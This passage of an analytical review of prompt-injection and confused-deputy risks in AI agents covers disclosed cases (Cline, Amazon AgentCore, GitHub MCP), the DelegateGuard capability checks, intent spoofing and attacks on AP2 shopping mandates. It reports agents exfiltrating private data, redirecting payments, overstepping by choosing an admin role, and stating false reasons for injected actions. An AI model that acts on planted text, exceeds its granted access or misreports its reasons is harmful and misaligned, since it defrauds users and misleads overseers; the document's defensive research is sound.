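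Individual models varied widely around these averages. Among the cheaper models, gpt-4o-mini and glm-4.5-air made the unauthorised call in every trial. Among the flagships, gemini-3.1-pro-preview never made it and glm-5.2 had a rate of 0.087, but other flagships had much higher rates. The difference between the groups has no confidence interval, and the group labels reflect price and suitability for heavy use, not which models companies deploy. A firm that chose a model by its price category could therefore badly misjudge how well it resists planted instructions.

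The framing of the request also made a large difference. In a separate set of paired tests, the attempt rate for mistral-large was 0.027 when the planted text was a crude demand and 0.459 when it tied the same action to the task. For glm-4.7, the rate rose from 0.283 to 1.000. One researcher wrote all the scenarios, and each was a single exchange, so the tests are better evidence that framing matters than of the exact rates to expect in an office.

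An attempt rate is not a breach rate, because a harmful call can still fail. The tests ran in a sandbox that blocked real transfers and counted a trial as soon as the model made the call. In a deployed system, the risk from one planted text is roughly

P(breach) = P(agent reads the text) × P(model attempts the action, having read it) × P(nothing stops the attempt)

Mellafe Zuvic gave the fraudulent payout task to gpt-4o-mini and glm-4.5-air, and both attempted the payout in all ten trials, an attempt rate of 1.0. ScopeGate refused every attempt, so no money would have moved. But a model with an attempt rate of 0.01 can still cause a serious loss if it has a broad credential and nothing checks its calls.

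### The NCSC's objection and the developers' reply

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that training can ever make models fully resistant to planted instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which somebody types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command separately from the form's contents so that the database doesn't run those contents as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives all its text as one sequence and predicts what comes next.

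David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because the technology has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. In his view, training a model to favour instructions over data, or marking which text is data, can make attacks harder, but the risk may never disappear as it can for databases. His December 2025 post advises designers to concentrate on fixed safeguards that limit what the system can do, and to log failed tool calls, which may reveal an attacker still refining an attack. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

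One rule that David C recommends would reduce an agent's privileges to those of the person whose text it is processing. While reading a supplier's invoice, the bookkeeping assistant couldn't edit supplier records, because the supplier can't edit them either. The fraud would fail however persuasive the planted line was. But the rule would also stop the assistant from entering genuine new details from an invoice, which is the kind of task that makes developers want a model with judgement.

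OpenAI accepts much of the NCSC's premise. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reports that the company has said prompt injection may never be fully solved. The low rates of 2026 are consistent with the NCSC's claim that developers can reduce the risk but perhaps not remove it. The disagreement is about how much authority an agent should have while some risk remains.

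The developers reply that no single layer has to be perfect. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI companies, calls agent security a shared responsibility. Anthropic argues that because its injection probes act on incoming text and its classifier for tool calls acts on outgoing actions, an attacker has to defeat both.

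A second layer adds less protection if it tends to miss the same attacks as the first. If each layer missed 10% of attacks and the misses were unrelated, only 1% would get past both. Against the stronger version of Shade, probes cut successful attempts on Fable 5.1 by more than three-quarters, but on Sonnet 5 with extended reasoning by only about a fifth. Perhaps the attacks that succeed against the more resistant model are also the hardest for probes to detect. In that case, multiplying the layers' separate failure rates would underestimate how many attacks get past both.

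### When people approve almost everything

A person who confirms each risky action should be a good final check because they know what they wanted, but users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests. An earlier Anthropic figure, cited in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, was 93%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

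Most permission requests are harmless and deserve approval, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is stronger evidence of it. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced one ordinary permission request with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, and its rate did not fall as sessions grew longer.

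The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not for what, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic ran the study in support of a product change, but the difference is too large for moderate bias in either direction to reverse. The classifier still let through 116 dangerous commands, about one in nine.

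Data from real use support the same conclusion, though less firmly. In sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic looked for serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. It found such harm in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those that used the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work might explain part of the gap.

Anthropic responded by asking users for approval less often. In March 2026 it introduced auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each tool call and users see no routine approval requests (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). It made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most paid individual and team plans from August, and in October announced the same change for most other Claude apps. The software returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.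 Auto mode also suspends any standing permission broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, because commands could then bypass the classifier.

In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. The classifier blocked the action because the role granted far more access than the employee had asked for. No attacker was involved, and a person clicking through approval requests could easily have missed the difference between two role names.

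In auto mode, a trained classifier outside the agent's model makes the routine decisions that a person would otherwise make, but it can make mistakes that a fixed rule would not. In a two-week exercise, Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier at first missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic also designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do so has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

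People seem to check more carefully when a decision covers more than one step. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections may be about the plan's quality rather than its safety, but they show that users read the plans. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

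## Do authority checks stop confused-deputy attacks?

Claude Code's classifier and the human reviewers it replaces both assess whether an action looks dangerous. An authority check only looks up permissions, so its result doesn't depend on how persuasive the planted text is. Three published disclosures are detailed enough to work out where such a check would have helped.

### Three recorded cases

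Cline is an open-source coding assistant with about five million installs. In December 2025, its developers set up an agent, running on Claude, to sort the issues (bug reports and requests) filed in Cline's GitHub repository. Anyone with a GitHub account could file an issue, and the agent could run shell commands on its host machine. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), a hostile issue title could therefore lead the agent to run a stranger's code. The agent's GitHub permissions only let it read the repository and write to issues, but it shared a store of build files with the program that published Cline's nightly releases. An attacker could plant files there and wait for the release program, which held the publishing credentials, to run them.

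Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw on 1 January 2026. Cline removed the agent on 9 February, within half an hour of Khan's public disclosure. Eight days later, an unknown party released an altered version of Cline's command-line tool, using a publishing token that Cline had meant to cancel. For about eight hours, anyone who installed that version also got a second program they had not asked for. That program was legitimate software, and Cline found no malicious code or theft of user data. The token probably leaked through the agent, but nobody has proved it. In *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), Khan describes signs that somebody had tampered with the build files around the start of February. He says how they got in is "unclear", but calls the issue-sorting agent "the most obvious path".

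The agent acted with Cline's authority, but a stranger started its task by filing an issue. The stranger had no right to run code on Cline's machines and the agent did, so the case meets Siu and colleagues' formal condition for a confused deputy. A check on the stranger's rights would have refused the command. Khan recommended limiting an agent that sorts issues to reading files and using a few GitHub commands, and giving the nightly releases credentials that cannot publish the main product. The agent's narrow GitHub token gave little protection because the agent could use the shell to gain authority that the token did not cover.

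Two flaws in Amazon's AgentCore, a service for building and running agents, put customers' cloud credentials at risk. AgentCore includes a sandbox, Code Interpreter, where agents can run code. On 28 September 2026 the security company BeyondTrust described the flaws, which affected the function that installs software packages there. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* that a crafted package name could run commands inside the sandbox. The name might come from a user, from untrusted material the agent had processed, or from a file in someone else's repository. If the customer had given the sandbox an execution role, an identity with its own permissions on Amazon's cloud (AWS), the commands could read that role's temporary credentials. The attacker's activity could then look like that of the customer's application.

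This attack was a demonstration by the researcher Sergio Garcia, and it required hostile input, an unpatched version and an attached role together. It did not breach the sandbox. In *CVE-2026-12530* (2026), AWS attributes the first fault to an incomplete list of forbidden characters. AWS replaced the list with a pattern that package names had to match, but the pattern was too loose and Garcia bypassed it too. In *A Package Name Was All It Took*, Smith (2026) describes the repair that worked, in which the function quotes each name so that the shell treats it as text rather than as a command.

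Two of the four views offer a safeguard here. A check on argument values could have compared the package name with an approved list before the function ran. AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) advises customers who cannot upgrade to keep untrusted or model-generated input away from the function. A narrow credential would have limited the loss, and BeyondTrust recommends attaching no role when the code does not need AWS. Training the model would help only when the hostile name passes through the model. It would help even less with another AgentCore fault, fixed by AWS by 31 July, in which the software that runs agents accepted tool calls from the caller, although the model normally writes them. AWS (2026) notes that the possible damage was limited to the tools the customer had configured.

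The earliest of the three disclosures is the hardest for an authority check to stop. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025), by the security company Invariant Labs, describes an attack on agents that use GitHub's official MCP server. The user connects an agent to their GitHub account, giving it access to their public and private repositories. A stranger then files an issue containing malicious instructions in a public repository. When the user asks the agent to look at the open issues, it reads the private repositories and copies what it finds into a public pull request (a proposed change to the code). Invariant Labs demonstrated the attack with Claude 4 Opus and test repositories, and the leaked details included the user's salary and a plan to move abroad.

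The user was entitled to do everything the agent did, so checking the user's permissions would have found nothing wrong. A token limited to the public repository would have stopped the leak. So would comparing the agent's actions with the user's intent, because a request to look at issues gives no reason to open private files or propose a change. Claude Desktop, the program used in the demonstration, asks the user to approve each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "always allow" and stop watching. Invariant Labs proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule that its software enforces.

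### How DelegateGuard limits a delegate

These cases suggest that a check should cover where data may go, and for what purpose, as well as who may open it. In *DelegateGuard*, Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) built such a check for agents that pass work to other agents. In their main example, a user asks an orchestrator agent to summarise a confidential contract. The orchestrator writes the summary and hands the formatting to a worker agent. Somebody has hidden an instruction in the contract to send its restrictive clauses to an outside address.

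Every agent in DelegateGuard holds a capability, in Hardy's sense of an unforgeable reference. Each capability is tied to a grant with seven fields:

G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩

Here h is the holder, p the purpose, L the labels of the data the holder may handle, O the operations it may perform and S the destinations it may send data to. The number d limits how many further levels of delegation may follow, and r records whether somebody has revoked the grant. In the contract example, the two grants look like this:

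| Field | Orchestrator | Formatting worker |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Summarise the contract | Format the summary |
| Data labels | Confidential contract | Confidential contract |
| Operations | Read, transform, transmit, delegate | Transform, transmit |
| Destinations | Reply to the user, internal systems | Reply to the user |
| Delegation depth | At least 1 | Lower than the orchestrator's |

When an agent proposes an action, ordinary code outside the model compares it with the grant. The action has an actor h_a, a purpose p_a, an operation o_a, a destination s_a and a set of labels L_a for the data it would move. DelegateGuard permits it only if

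h_a = h, p_a ⪯ p, o_a ∈ O, L_a ⊆ L, s_a ∈ S, and every grant in the chain is still active,

where ⪯ means "the same as, or part of". One failed condition is enough for a refusal. If the hidden instruction leads the worker to send the clauses to the outside address, s_a is not in S and the transmission fails. The worker can still return the formatted summary to the user.

An attacker might try to get round this by having an agent create a helper with wider permissions. DelegateGuard therefore applies a rule of attenuation whenever an agent delegates. The new grant, marked with a prime, must satisfy

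p′ ⪯ p, L′ ⊆ L, O′ ⊆ O, S′ ⊆ S, d′ < d.

The orchestrator has no outside address, so it cannot give one to the worker. If it tries, DelegateGuard rejects the attempt before the worker starts. The chain must end because d falls at each step.

If the user cancels the summary, DelegateGuard revokes the orchestrator's grant and every grant that descends from it. This matters because agent software often queues jobs, and a worker may start its job after the user has cancelled the task.

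All of this depends on the first grant, which no language model may write. A component called the adapter derives it from the user's task, using fixed templates in the prototype. The programs that connect agents to mailboxes or repositories attach the data labels. If the adapter or one of these programs makes a mistake, DelegateGuard will enforce the incorrect grant or label.

### What DelegateGuard stopped

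Tran-Truong and colleagues tested five kinds of office work: sorting e-mail, scheduling meetings, summarising contracts, reviewing code and following up with customers. Their most realistic test used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Agents exchanged free-form messages, read hostile text and could revise their plan once after a refusal. Data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked workflows without DelegateGuard and in 9 of 45 with it. Agents using DelegateGuard also completed all 45 matching harmless workflows. In one e-mail task, the model proposed the same forbidden transmission again after a refusal, and DelegateGuard refused it again.

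All nine leaks came from code review, where the agent's legitimate job was to post a comment that outsiders could read. Each of the five kinds of work had nine attacked runs, so DelegateGuard stopped none of the leaks in code review and all of them in the other four.

A simple allowlist, which is a list of permitted destinations, might have produced the same fall in leaks. In separate runs with scripted agents, the leak rate was 73% with no defence and 20% with either DelegateGuard or an allowlist. The two defences performed differently against a further set of attacks, designed to stay within the permissions an agent already had or to exploit a cancelled task or the wrong data.

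| Check | Leaks in 26 adaptive attacks | Harmless tasks blocked, of 5 | Actions allowed after cancellation, of 5 | Wrong data allowed to a permitted destination, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Allowlist | 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Label tracking | 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Output monitor | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unlike DelegateGuard, the allowlist doesn't track which tasks have been cancelled or which data an agent is sending to an approved destination. The output monitor looks for a marker planted in the secret text and blocks any message that contains it. It stopped every leak but blocked four of five legitimate tasks, because users and internal systems often need the confidential text. The label-tracking system was a simplified stand-in, and Tran-Truong and colleagues accept that a fuller version could do better.

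Some of the study's larger numbers are weaker evidence. DelegateGuard made the right decision on all 517,401 messages in a public archive of e-mail from the energy company Enron, allowing each reply to the user and blocking each copy to an outside address. Any program that correctly compared the destination with a list would have done the same, so this shows only that the software works at scale. The researchers also built the workflows on which they ran the attacks. Their use of a weak model matters less, because they were testing the monitor. In a simpler test, Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 of 45 trials and another small model did so in 44, which gave the monitor many actions to block. A more resistant model would have proposed fewer, and the monitor's benefit would have looked smaller.

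### One destination too many

The researchers also tested an unchanged DelegateGuard with errors in the first grant. When they added a single outside address "for convenience", 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. The other 15 failed only because they relied on a cancelled task. Every delegation still narrowed its parent's authority and every action still passed the test, but the parent's authority now included the attacker's destination.

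Most other mistakes were safer. Adding an operation that nobody used had no effect. Leaving out the permission to transmit, or giving data the wrong label, blocked legitimate work without helping the attacker. A firm would notice these last two errors quickly because its agents would stop working, but it might not notice the extra address until somebody used it.

Convenient defaults can produce grants like this. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a starter toolkit for AgentCore that automatically creates an execution role when a developer deploys an agent. A developer who accepts the default gives the agent permissions without writing any of them. DelegateGuard would require a person or a company rule to confirm every new outside destination. Human review makes sense here because these requests should be rarer than tool calls, but it relies on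 someone recognising a bad address.

### Why a check that ignores content must miss some leaks

A stricter version of the same check could not have prevented the leaks in code review, as Tran-Truong and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1. The proposition covers any check that decides based on the holder, purpose, labels, operation, destination and chain of grants, but ignores the message's content and size. If such a check permits an agent to use a destination that outsiders can see, then in at least one possible run the check allows the agent to send a secret there.

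The proof compares two messages. Suppose an agent may post review comments on a public repository. In one run it suggests a clearer name for a variable, and in another it publishes the details of a security flaw that the developers have not yet fixed. The holder, purpose, declared labels, operation and destination are the same in both runs. Since the check does not read the comment, its inputs are also the same, and it must give the same answer. It permits the harmless comment because posting comments is the agent's job, so it also permits the one that reveals the flaw to anyone who visits the repository.

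The check could tell the two comments apart if they had different labels, but the grant in the code-review workflow deliberately allowed material about the unfixed flaw to reach review comments because the task required it. Removing that label from the grant would have blocked the legitimate work along with the attack. The design also makes trusted connectors responsible for labels, but the adaptive tests let the sending agent declare its own, so a compromised worker could leave the label off. Better label tracking would prevent this if the label survives when a model rewrites the text.

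The remaining option is to inspect the message itself. GitHub (2025) added such a check three months after the Invariant Labs disclosure. Its MCP server now scans tool calls that involve public repositories and, by default, blocks those containing secrets such as access tokens. GitHub warns that the scan "won't stop non-secret data leaks". It would probably have missed the demonstration's leak, because a salary or a plan to move abroad is ordinary text without the recognisable format of a token.

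Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend combining their authority check with a content check on output to destinations that outsiders can see. This should avoid many of the output monitor's mistakes, because the monitor would no longer inspect replies to the user, but they have not tested the combination. Their test was also easier than real use, because the monitor only searched for a known marker. A real monitor would have to detect secrets that the agent had paraphrased, which requires the judgement about meaning that the authority check was supposed to avoid.

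### Permitted actions that are harmful together

Proposition 1 concerns a single message. Harm can also come from a series of actions that are each acceptable. An agent with permission to read a customer database and permission to send files over the network can do both in turn and copy the database to a stranger. AEGIS answers this in its AIAM-1 draft with a rule that permissions do not add up:

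permitted(A) and permitted(B) ⇏ permitted(A, then B)

A system that follows the rule has to treat the sequence as an operation of its own, with its own decision.

The problem is harder when the permissions come from different organisations. In AEGIS's example, a hospital lets an agent query patient records, and a research institute separately lets the same agent export data for analysis. The agent queries the records under the hospital's authority and exports them under the institute's, although neither organisation approved sending patient records out of the hospital. AEGIS notes that this would violate HIPAA, the US medical privacy law.

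Attenuation does not prevent this, because neither the hospital's grant nor the institute's widens at any step. The two chains are separate and valid, and the harm occurs when the agent moves data from one to the other. AEGIS would record both sources of authority and refuse the action, or refer it to a person, if more than one party is accountable for it. It rates the remaining risk as medium because somebody has to foresee each dangerous pairing and write a policy for it.

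The number of pairings grows quickly with the number of tools. An agent with 50 tools has 50 × 49 = 2,450 ordered pairs of different tools, and 117,600 ordered sequences of three. Most are harmless, and AEGIS leaves open whether software could identify all the meaningful ones. AIAM-1 is also restricted to a single organisation, while the example involves two. If the hospital and the institute each ran their own gateway, each would see only its half of the sequence.

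Labels could make some of this listing unnecessary. Suppose the hospital's connector labels the records as patient data and the label stays with them. Under DelegateGuard's test, the export would need a grant that covers that label. The institute's grant would not cover it unless the institute had named the hospital's data, so the check would refuse the export even if nobody had predicted this combination. However, the two organisations would have to agree on what the labels mean, and the check would allow the export if the institute's grant covered "patient data" in general.

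A coarser approach is to look for dangerous combinations of access instead of particular sequences of tools. Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, calls one combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. The GitHub agent had all three. A firm can check for them before an agent starts and remove one. Invariant Labs' rule of one repository per session does this for GitHub by keeping private repositories out of a session that reads public issues, but it also prevents legitimate work that spans two repositories.

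A rule applied to each session separately can also miss a sequence of actions that spans several. An agent with long-term memory could read a private file on Monday and write what it remembers into a public comment on Friday. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions. Low attack rates on existing benchmarks are therefore little evidence that agents resist such attacks.

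### What remains in dispute

Few people would now argue that an agent that sorts bug reports needs a shell, or that a sandbox needs cloud credentials it never uses. They disagree about agents that must read confidential material and also write where outsiders can see. Advocates of narrow authority think no agent should do both, and that the firm should split the work between two agents. Model developers would rather keep the agent useful and rely on its judgement about what to post, with classifiers as a second layer. Checks on intent are a middle option. They would have caught the unexpected pull request in the GitHub case, but they are less effective when the user has asked for a public comment and the attacker changes only its wording. That kind of change got past IntentFlow.

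Current results don't settle whether authority checks stop confused-deputy attacks. DelegateGuard's tests used open models, and researchers who knew the attacks wrote the grants. The developers' tests of newer models measured general resistance to planted text but did not separately measure leaks through a channel that the agent had permission to use.

A better experiment would use tasks that need both confidential data and a public destination, such as code review or answering customers on a forum. Administrators who had not seen the attacks would write the grants. Each task would run with a cheap model and a flagship one, first with an authority check alone, then with an added intent check, an added content monitor on the public destination, or both. The attacker would adapt to each arrangement and have a fixed number of attempts. The researchers would separately count completed tasks,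 leaks through permitted destinations, and leaks through destinations the task never needed.

If the flagship model with only an authority check rarely leaked secrets through the permitted destination, even after many attempts, developers would have a much stronger case for trusting its judgement. If leaks rose with the number of attempts, as they did when Gray Swan's attacker faced newer Claude models, firms would have good reason to keep agents that read secrets away from public channels. Frequent leaks through unneeded destinations would suggest that administrators had granted too much access, which a better model or content monitor would not fix.

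## Can an agent's stated intent be trusted after it reads hostile text?

An agent with permission to post review comments can post the comment its user wants or one an attacker wants. The agent's stated reason may not reveal which it posted, because the model gives that reason after reading the hostile text, and text that changed the action may also have shaped the explanation.

### How a planted line becomes a reason

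Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, write an agent's loop of reading and acting in roughly this form:

next intention = f(Update(B, O), G)

G is the user's goal, B is what the agent currently believes, and O is the result of its last action. The goal stays the same, but hostile text arrives in O and changes the agent's beliefs about how to reach it.

If the bookkeeping firm's system also asks for an intent claim, the fraud proceeds like this:

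1. The assistant opens an invoice, and the planted line about a new bank account enters its context as part of a tool result.
2. The model accepts the line as news about the supplier and adds an edit to its plan.
3. The same model, with the same line still in its context, writes the reason for the edit: "routine supplier update".
4. The policy engine, the software that decides whether to allow the action, reads this reason as evidence that the edit serves the user's goal.
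5. The edit succeeds, and the success message enters the context too. Paying the invoice to the new account now looks like the natural next step.

At the fourth step, the policy engine treats the reason as independent evidence, although it comes from the same model and the same invoice as the action. The value of the reason depends on how often it would accompany an attack:

odds of an attack after reading the reason = odds before × P(reason | attack) / P(reason | honest work)

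Suppose an agent gives "routine supplier update" as its reason for 80% of honest edits but only 8% of attacks. Seeing that reason would cut the odds of an attack to a tenth of what they were. But an attacker who plants the reason along with the instruction can raise the 8% to 80%, and then the policy engine can't use it to distinguish attacks from honest edits.

Shi, Du and colleagues propose basing permission on what the agent has read and what the action could damage. They divide a trust score by a risk score. Trust falls if the agent's sources or tools are unreliable, and risk rises if the action exposes secrets, is hard to undo or affects many systems. The agent acts alone if the ratio is high, asks the user if it is moderate, and stops if it is low. The calculation does not use the agent's explanation. However, trust also depends on the model's certainty and consistency, and a well-planted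 falsehood could leave both high.

### Four cases that need different defences

Hostile or mistaken input can corrupt the goal, a fact, a value or a message from another agent.

| Case | Example | Does the stated reason match what drove the action? |
|---|---|---|
| A false reason for a changed goal | The assistant edits a bank account because an invoice told it to, and calls the edit routine | No |
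| A sincere reason built on a planted falsehood | A shopping agent picks the dearer shoes because the merchant falsely says the cheaper pair is no longer sold | Yes |
| A wrong value inside a correct purpose | An agent sends a report "to my manager" but uses the legal team's address | Yes |
| A forged purpose passed on by another agent | A sub-agent approves a higher spending limit because another agent says the checkout needs it | Yes, but the purpose came from an attacker |

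Only the false reason is clearly intent spoofing, because it is the only case in which the claim differs from what is driving the action. A perfect lie detector would catch it, but the other three cases could still pass.

Agents can give false reasons for their actions after reading hostile text. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a system that reviews agents' tool calls, warns its reviewing model that agents sometimes follow an instruction they have read but say that a value they used came from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which one type of success criterion required contestants to make the agent give a convincing but false explanation of the harmful action as well as take it.

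### Do stated reasons match what drives a model's answers?

An agent's statements of intent would be more useful if models usually reported the real causes of their decisions, a property researchers call faithfulness. Nobody can observe those causes directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, and that the conclusions of these tests vary between tasks and models.

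Rastogi (2026) ran one such test in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* He asked six small open models to choose between candidates, such as films, using short profiles. Each model then named a candidate it had ruled out and said what that candidate's profile lacked. If, for example, the model said that a profile didn't mention the director's death, Rastogi added a sentence that did and asked again. As a control, he added an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead.

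When three of the models chose among four candidates, adding the missing fact moved the choice towards the rejected candidate more often than adding the irrelevant sentence did (odds ratio 3.57), so the stated reason seems to have mattered there. The difference was not statistically significant when the same models had six candidates, or in the other three models. The irrelevant sentence also had more effect on the candidate the model had named than on one it hadn't mentioned, so some of the movement had nothing to do with the reason's content. About 32% of the specific complaints were plainly wrong, because the profile already contained what the model said was missing.

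In a pilot, models gave a reason of this kind for 20.8% of items without being asked and for 72.5% when asked, and their accuracy was almost the same in both cases. A system that demands a reason for every action will usually get one, whether or not the reason affected the decision. Rastogi's models had at most 14 billion parameters and were tested without an attacker, so his percentages may not apply to the models that firms use for important work.

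Other evidence is more favourable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether models' explanations of their own answers helped other models predict the first models' behaviour. For the best performers, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions, so they do contain information about how a model decides. But a policy engine has to rely on explanations when an attacker is trying to make them misleading, and models can leave out an influence even without an attacker. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites research in which models used a hint to answer a question while denying that they had seen it.

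### What AP2's signatures prove

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, puts purpose into signed records. It lets a shopping agent buy things for a user, and AP2's website says that standards work will continue at FIDO, an industry alliance for authentication standards. The protocol's signed records are called mandates. Its first version had three:

| Mandate | Who signs it | What a valid signature proves | What it leaves open |
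|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | The user, or software acting for them | The signer gave this shopping agent this goal, such as buying a certain shoe in a certain size | Whether the purchase will fit the goal |
| Cart | The merchant | The merchant offers these items at these prices, and nobody has altered the cart since | Why the agent chose these items |
| Payment | The user's wallet | The wallet authorised this payment method for this cart | Whether the cart is what the user wanted |

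Version 0.2 of AP2, released in April 2026, has two types of mandate. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers the payment. Each can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits, such as a maximum price or a list of permitted payees, before anyone has chosen a purchase, so it serves much of the same purpose as the old intent mandate. A closed mandate approves one checkout, which the merchant has also signed. If the user is present, they approve the closed mandates directly. If not, the user signs the open mandates in advance, the agent signs the closed ones with its own key, and the companies that receive them check the purchase against the limits.

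In both modes the shopping agent drafts the mandates, and the user approves them on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model may control. A signature can therefore prove that the user approved the text, but not that the agent wrote it without a merchant's influence.

The AP2 protocol's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treats every agent as a potential attacker. The limits in the mandates are supposed to keep the damage small.

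### Three attacks on a shopping agent

For *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a shopping agent on AP2's first version, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. When a merchant hid an instruction in a product description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, compared with none of ten without the instruction. A dishonest user who tried to obtain another customer's data succeeded in two of ten further trials. The study used one model and one shopping task, and tested no defence. It measured the ranking the agent showed, which may differ from what ends up in a signed cart.

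In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) used Google's reference code for version 0.2 to follow the attacks through to the signed cart. In their version of the data theft, the user is honest and the merchant plants the instruction. They also added an attack that contains no instruction, only a claim about stock or about which product has replaced another. The last column shows how their defence, A-VIP, responded.

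| Attack | What the merchant's text corrupts | Success rate | A-VIP's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault Whisper | The account whose payment details the agent looks up | 90% of 50 trials | Blocks it |
| Branded Whisper | The items, prices or payee in the signed cart | 56% of 50 trials | Blocks it |
| Selection Whisper | The agent's choice among the products on display | 73.3% of 90 trials | Shows the extra cost to the user |

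These rates reflect an attacker who keeps refining the wording. Over three rounds of refinement, Louck and colleagues raised the success rate from 32% to 90% for Vault Whisper and from 14% to 56% for Branded Whisper. The first two results come from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the sample agents' default model, and the third comes from its successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Selection Whisper succeeded only 23.3% of the time against the older model, so the upgrade made the agent easier to mislead with that attack.

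Selection Whisper is the clearest example of an agent sincerely giving a reason that rests on a planted falsehood. The agent can say that it chose the more expensive shoes because the cheaper pair was unavailable, and that may be its actual reason. Training a model to ignore planted instructions offers little protection, because the planted text contains only a supposed fact rather than an instruction.

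Selection Whisper succeeded between 23.3% and 73.3% of the time across 17 Google models, and the larger Pro models did no better than the cheaper ones. It succeeded 41.1% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 1.2% against Claude Opus 5, the only model in this test that resisted. Claude Opus 5 treated the claim as something to verify, and it checked availability with the merchant, suggested a third product or declined to recommend the unfamiliar expensive brand. In a related test of 27 models, Kimi K3 also resisted, with a rate of 3.1%, so resistance is not unique to one company's models.

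Google's consumer assistant rejected the merchant's claim in all eight trials when the user pasted it into the chat, but followed it in all 12 trials when the assistant fetched a web page containing it. The assistant never changed its recommendation when the page lacked the claim. On a more expensive setting, it once identified the text as a prompt injection test, but it followed the same text in 11 of the 12 other trials.

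### What A-VIP can block

A-VIP checks the records the agent produces and ignores the agent's reasons. Against Vault Whisper, it replaces the customer's identifier with a single-use token tied to the user's session, so the agent cannot name another customer's account. Against Branded Whisper, it saves a copy of the listing the agent displayed and rejects any cart with an item that was not on display, a changed price, a wrong total or a different payee. In the tests, these checks blocked both attacks and did not reject any legitimate purchase.

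The same checks accepted all 68 carts that Selection Whisper had corrupted, because each cart contained a real product at its displayed price. A-VIP therefore has a separate rule that requires the user's confirmation when the agent picks a product that costs more than the cheapest suitable one. This rule flagged all 68 carts. It also required confirmation for all 16 legitimate requests for a premium product with no stated budget, but for none of the eight that stated a budget.

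Louck and colleagues say that stating a budget removes the extra prompts without weakening the protection. That seems too optimistic, because they also say that a stated budget makes confirmation unnecessary, so a merchant could steer the agent to a more expensive product that still fits the budget. The rule also doesn't catch a dishonest claim about the cheapest product, and it fails if the user approves prompts without reading them, as many of Claude Code's testers did.

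AP2's built-in payment limits would stop some of the attacks if developers used them. The sample agent for absent users sets a payee list and a maximum amount, and in a replay these limits rejected every redirected payment and every inflated price. The sample agent for users who are present leaves the limits empty.

### When another agent supplies the purpose

Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) examined all of version 0.2 in *Beyond the Mandate* and catalogued 48 threats. They rated eight "high" severity in at least one of five ways to deploy the protocol, including hostile text that reaches the agent before anyone signs. The severity scores average a standard rating with points for traits such as autonomy and tool use, so they can be used to rank threats but not to estimate how often attacks succeed.

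One of their demonstrations comes close to a forged purpose passed between agents. A user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. One of the shopping agent's sub-agents compares each proposed mandate with the user's request. Its original instructions were to raise an alarm if the mandate exceeded the user's limit, but a later update let it accept differences that the context seemed to justify.

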